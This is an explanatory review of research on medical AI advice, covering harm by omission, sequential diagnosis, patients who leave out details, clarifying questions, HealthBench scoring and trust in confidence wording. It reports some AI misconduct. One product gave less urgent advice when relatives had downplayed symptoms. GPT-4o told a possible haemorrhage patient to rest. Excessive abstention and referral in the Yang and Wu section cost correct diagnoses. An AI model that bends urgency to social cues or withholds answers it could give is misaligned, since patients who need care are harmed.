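Both repairs helped, and together they beat ordinary retrieval in all nine models the researchers tested. But the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did best without documents. Kim and colleagues suggest that these models already know most of what the textbooks contain, so they gain little from good passages and can still be misled by bad ones.

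Strong models still need retrieval for information they can't recall from training, such as a guideline that changed last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's record. Published cases and exam questions mostly test established knowledge and rarely depend on such information. In Ahmed and colleagues' study of outdated medical advice, giving the open models current documents corrected nearly all of their errors.

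The repaired system still had serious weaknesses. In a sample of the *JAMA* cases, 36.3% of the passages it cited were irrelevant. Searching with the model's own reasoning can also reinforce a wrong first guess. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, but the model initially favoured parvovirus, so it searched for parvovirus and found nothing on ehrlichiosis. Dermatologists who reviewed diagnoses for 40 real patients found that a severe or urgent condition was missing in six cases, whether the model had used repaired retrieval, ordinary retrieval or none.

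### Harm by omission

An answer can miss an urgent condition without containing a false statement. Most measures of hallucination check the claims an answer makes, so an answer that omits a step the patient needs can still get a perfect score. Exam results don't reveal such omissions either, and they no longer separate the best systems. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports a score of 100% on MedQA, a widely used set of exam questions.

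*First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026) measures potential harm. The researchers chose 100 cases across ten specialties from requests for written advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They changed details to protect the patients. They also wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated past illness.

The researchers then compiled 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, some sensible and some dangerous. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as a harm of commission. The researchers classed a harm as severe only when all three physicians did.

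A patient with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving it more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction.

The study's main score penalises both kinds of harm. Precision is the share of the recommended actions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer recommended:

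F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose the right response to a urinary infection is antibiotics (severe if omitted), a urine test (moderate) and advice on when to return (mild). An answer that correctly recommends the test and the advice but omits the antibiotics has a precision of 100%. Its recall is (8 + 1) / (24 + 8 + 1), or 27%, and its F1 is 43%. Counting the actions equally would give a recall of 67%, which understates the importance of the missing antibiotics.

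The researchers tested 20 general models and four clinical products that use retrieval. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A control that recommended doing nothing had a rate of 37%, so every system was better than no advice, but the worst system's rate was only about a third lower.

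These rates don't predict injuries, because they are calculated as if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing. The automatic grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other, but it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor might leave out as unnecessary detail. Still, a reader can't tell from an incomplete answer that something is missing.

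### Clinical products and physicians

The four clinical products did better than the strongest general models, which is surprising after Kim and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4. Nobody ran the same products with retrieval switched off, so their advantage could come from built-in instructions as much as from the documents. The general models did their best only when a prompt asked them to be thorough, whereas many of the clinical products did better without that prompt. *First, do NOHARM* suggests that the companies had already written suitable instructions into their products. *First, do NOHARM* also cites a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Vishwanath and colleagues, in which general models beat specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks.

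The researchers also ran a randomised study with 101 general physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resources they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

The chat records help explain this. GPT-5.4 had often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan. Adding all of its suggestions to the physicians' plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's own. Some evidence therefore goes unused even after the model has written it down. Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more didn't do better.

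A second model can catch some of the errors. Having a model from a different company review an answer improved the score by 2.6 points more than having a model review its own. However, the strength of the model that wrote the final version mattered more than which company had built it.

### Asking before answering

In all these tests, the model receives a fixed description of the patient. It can look up medical literature, but if the description doesn't mention whether the patient has a fever, it can't find out, as a doctor usually can. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that works more like a doctor. It simulates a panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask about the patient's history and what to look for in the examination, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

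*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or physician starts with a short summary. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the rest of the case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Each visit and medical test adds to the cost, so ordering everything is expensive.

In results Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system made the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

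Gathering evidence in steps gives a model an alternative to guessing and abstaining. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having disease A and a 40% chance of having disease B, and a wrong diagnosis is harmful enough that the system should give one only when it is at least 90% sure. With a fixed description, it has to abstain. Now suppose a test is positive in 90% of patients with A and 10% of those with B:

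| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 60% | 40% | Order the test |
| Positive result | 93% | 7% | Diagnose A |
| Negative result | 14% | 86% | Order another test |

The test comes back positive 58% of the time, and one result is then enough. Otherwise, the system is close to the threshold for B and has identified what it still has to rule out.

This only works if the system picks useful questions, and most of that skill seems to come from the underlying model. In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's o3 took the same test without the simulated panel and was right in 78.6% of cases, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. With the panel, the system was right in 79.9% of cases at $2,397 per case, or 85.5% at $7,184. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. Begeek's *DxO* (2026)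 also reports that the results depend heavily on the model and that the gains in emergency cases were limited. Because o3 and the physicians also had to ask for each finding, the comparison shows who asked better questions, but not how much asking improves on having a full description of the case.

Models can also do well with little information and no chance to ask for more. In another 2026 *Science* study, by Brodeur and colleagues, a model diagnosed patients from what was known early in an emergency visit. According to Human Progress, it gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of cases, compared with 50 to 55% for physicians. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's o1, which is already two years old. Incomplete information makes diagnosis hard for physicians too, so a model's error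 rate is difficult to interpret without theirs for comparison.

A system that gets 83% of very hard cases right still gets about one in six wrong. In a 2026 *JAMA Network Open* study by Rao and colleagues, as summarised by M3 Global Research, models tended to settle on one diagnosis too early when several were still possible. When a system gathers evidence in steps, a premature diagnosis also determines which tests it orders next, much as the parvovirus guess determined the search.

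The simulation was also easier than work in a hospital, because a gatekeeper with the whole case file replied to every request. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish any effect on patients. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where there will be no such gatekeeper.

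## Patients who leave out details

People who ask a chatbot about their health often leave out something important. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, notes that patients don't always know which details matter. For example, one person asked how to lower a lab value and only later mentioned that a doctor had called it genetic.

Doctors learn to ask about details that patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis.

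### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied what happens when ordinary people describe a medical problem to a chatbot. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searched the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old.

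Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. They chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one of the listed conditions counted as correct. Each group gave 600 answers.

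The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table gives the percentage of cases with a correct result.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant named one in the final answer | below 34.5 | below 34.5 | below 34.5 |
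| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chose the right response | below 44.2 | below 44.2 | below 44.2 |

Participants who used chatbots chose the right response about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If, for example, a third of the chatbot users had named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

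The first three rows show that relevant conditions were missed at two points. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 69% when a participant described it. In at least half of the conversations that included a relevant condition, the participant still didn't name one afterward.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat because it didn't penalize wrong conditions. A longer list was more likely to include a right one, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But this can't explain why the models mentioned relevant conditions less often in conversation.

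### Missing symptoms and unused suggestions

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or on their own. In a scenario about gallstones, one participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to the right condition.

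Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Even without that detail, the model had enough information to recommend urgent care, or at least to ask how the headache began, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also be a sign of meningitis.

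Some errors had causes other than omitted details. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In another, it recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants struggled to recognise the models' good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of which were correct. Of the conditions that participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Physicians using GPT-5.4 also left out good suggestions, as the previous section described, so the problem isn't limited to people without medical training or to old models.

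The participants were acting out written scenarios, without the pain or worry of a real illness. They had every relevant detail on the screen, and many still left some out. Newer models might ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

Some evidence suggests that newer products still misjudge urgency. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent when friends or family had played down the symptoms.

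### Sound documents about the wrong problem

Retrieval can't supply a symptom the patient didn't mention, because the system builds its search from the message. Suppose a woman types, "I have a terrible headache and light hurts my eyes. What should I do?" She leaves out that the pain reached its worst within a minute. A headache like that can mean bleeding around the brain, and she should call an ambulance.

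With invented similarity scores, the search might rank two passages like this:

| Passage | Her message | Her message plus "It reached its worst within a minute" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Migraine: rest in a dark, quiet room and take a painkiller | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Sudden severe headache: call an ambulance | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The system retrieves the migraine passage and tells her to rest. The passage is accurate, current and relevant to what she typed. It counts as sufficient context, and the advice is grounded in it. A better search program might rank the passage even higher because it matches her words so well.

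The model's confidence may not reveal the problem either. Imagine that 1,000 people send the same message, and ten of them have a bleed. A model that is 99% confident that the headache isn't a bleed is perfectly calibrated, and its answer easily passes a 90% threshold. Now suppose the model asks everyone whether the pain came on suddenly:

| Answer | Bleed | No bleed | Chance of a bleed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
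| Yes | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| No | 1 | 970 | 0.1% |

One question finds nine of the ten people in danger, at the cost of 20 unnecessary trips to hospital.

Retrieval can still help the model work out what to ask. A page listing the warning signs of a dangerous headache would include sudden onset, but only the patient can say whether hers was sudden.

The Oxford results fit this explanation. Command R+ searched the web, but its users named slightly fewer relevant conditions on average than GPT-4o's users. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

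### How well models ask

*MedClarify* (2026) reports that removing key information from medical cases raised models' diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 percentage points. A model can recover that information only if it notices that something is missing, asks the right questions and keeps asking until it has enough.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities separately in models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. On the logic problems, the models almost always noticed that something was missing, and wrongly judged a problem complete less than 1% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. They also had trouble choosing what to ask. No model identified exactly the right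 set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were.

The medical problems came from diagnostic pathways in guidelines and textbooks, where one answer determines the next question. For example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they collected all the necessary facts. Giving models the complete pathways made them much more accurate but didn't eliminate the errors, so a model can still question a patient badly when it has the right document.

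*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested newer models on 50 synthetic patients. Each model received 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a patient's recorded information and was not told how much was missing. It could diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or refer the patient to a clinician.

Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92% of the time when it had three quarters of the information, the same rate as when it had all of it. Qwen 3.8 27B requested more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the information, and still did so in 50% when it had everything. GPT-5.6 Terra requested more in only 2% of the complete cases, but it referred patients to a clinician more often than Gemini did. GPT-5.6 Terra ran with reasoning turned off, so these results may not reflect its best performance.

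Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen asked good questions by comparing the fact it chose with one picked at random from the same patient's record.

| After receiving the fact | Fact Qwen chose | Random fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Made a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Asking its own questions seemed to make Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but its diagnoses were no more reliable. With only 105 comparisons, even the increase in diagnoses could be due to chance.

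Like Microsoft's diagnosis simulation, these tests probably make asking look easier than it is with real patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated patients also struggled with different scenarios than people did.

### What HealthBench measures

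OpenAI's HealthBench includes asking for missing information among the skills it tests. It has 5,000 health conversations with laypeople and professionals, and "context-seeking" is one of its seven themes. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe how the scoring works. Doctors write criteria for each conversation, worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the total for the criteria that a response meets, divided by the maximum number of positive points:

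score = points earned / maximum positive points

A model can earn points on HealthBench for not asking for more details. In one example, a doctor wrote that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis was rapidly getting worse. The response earned five points for not asking for unnecessary details, but none of the five available for recommending emergency care early and clearly, so it scored 0.5.

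A newer version, HealthBench Professional, is better at distinguishing the strongest models. OpenAI reports a score of 64.7 out of 100 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores include a penalty of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2:

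68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.7

The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence about how models handle patients who leave things out. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the test as 525 cases in which a model writes the next reply to a clinician. Clinicians are much more likely than patients to know which details matter. The test also ends with that reply, so it can't show whether a patient would answer a clarifying question or follow the advice. On the original HealthBench, which includes laypeople, Astra scored 58.3 and Sol 57.0. OpenAI thinks that version is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. OpenAI also publishes only overall scores for these models, not scores for context-seeking.

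*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a model to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask about it when necessary, and check the question for false premises. All four models scored higher on HealthBench Professional with this prompt. Because the prompt covers several skills, the gain doesn't show how much better the models became at asking questions.

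### The cost of asking too much

Each question a model asks usually adds less than the one before. In the headache example, the first question finds nine of the ten people with a bleed, so a second question to the 971 people who answered "no" could find at most one more. Each question also delays the answer, and in an emergency even one unnecessary question can do harm.

A model that asks more questions doesn't necessarily give better answers. Yang and Wu cite a 2024 study, *MediQ*, in which telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. Huang and colleagues cite research by Laban and colleagues in which models did worse when instructions came in pieces over several messages instead of all at once.

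Yang and Wu's own results show that excessive caution can prevent many correct diagnoses. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses across the 200 tests. When it could also ask a question or refer the patient, it made 78 correct and 30 wrong ones, or 27 fewer correct diagnoses and two fewer errors. If withholding a diagnosis counts as zero, that trade is worthwhile only if an error does at least 13.5 times as much harm as a correct diagnosis does good.

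The net improvement also came entirely from the complete cases, in which Qwen made seven fewer wrong diagnoses and often asked for information that didn't exist. It made five more wrong diagnoses in the incomplete cases, where asking should have helped. These differences are small. The test also allowed only one question, and a longer conversation might have gone better.

People seem willing to answer relevant questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, interviewed people as they used chatbots for their own health concerns, and found that they valued such questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomised study at Google, 130 people then tried both Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context. They rated the trained version as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. That version also displayed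 its best answer so far beside its questions, so people could get advice before they finished answering. The study measured people's opinions, not whether the advice was correct.

### How wording affects trust

Readers may misjudge an answer even when the question is complete. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people could judge language models' answers. Participants read each answer and its explanation, without seeing the model's probabilities, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the models are now old.

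On the exam questions, people generally thought the answers were more reliable than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the AUROC figures show:

| Model | Questions | Model's token probabilities | People's estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short-answer trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

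The models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached the reader.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the answers the same but varied the explanations, which began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People trusted the answers less when the wording was less certain, as they should. But they also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate or help people spot the wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of confidence.

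Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where it did, such as those where "I am not sure" accompanied a low-probability answer. In these ratings, participants' trust was closer to the answers' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve.

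These participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, but many people in the Oxford study left out the model's correct suggestions. One likely reason is that Steyvers and colleagues' models gave one answer, while the Oxford chatbots often mentioned several conditions and people had to choose among them.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence wouldn't have protected the woman with the headache, because the model could be 99% confident and "I am sure" would match that. A more useful answer would state what it depends on: "If the pain reached its worst within a minute, call an ambulance now. If it built up gradually, it may be a migraine." This gives her the missing question and the advice in one message. The emergency instruction should come first because the Oxford participants were poor at picking the right suggestion out of a conversation.
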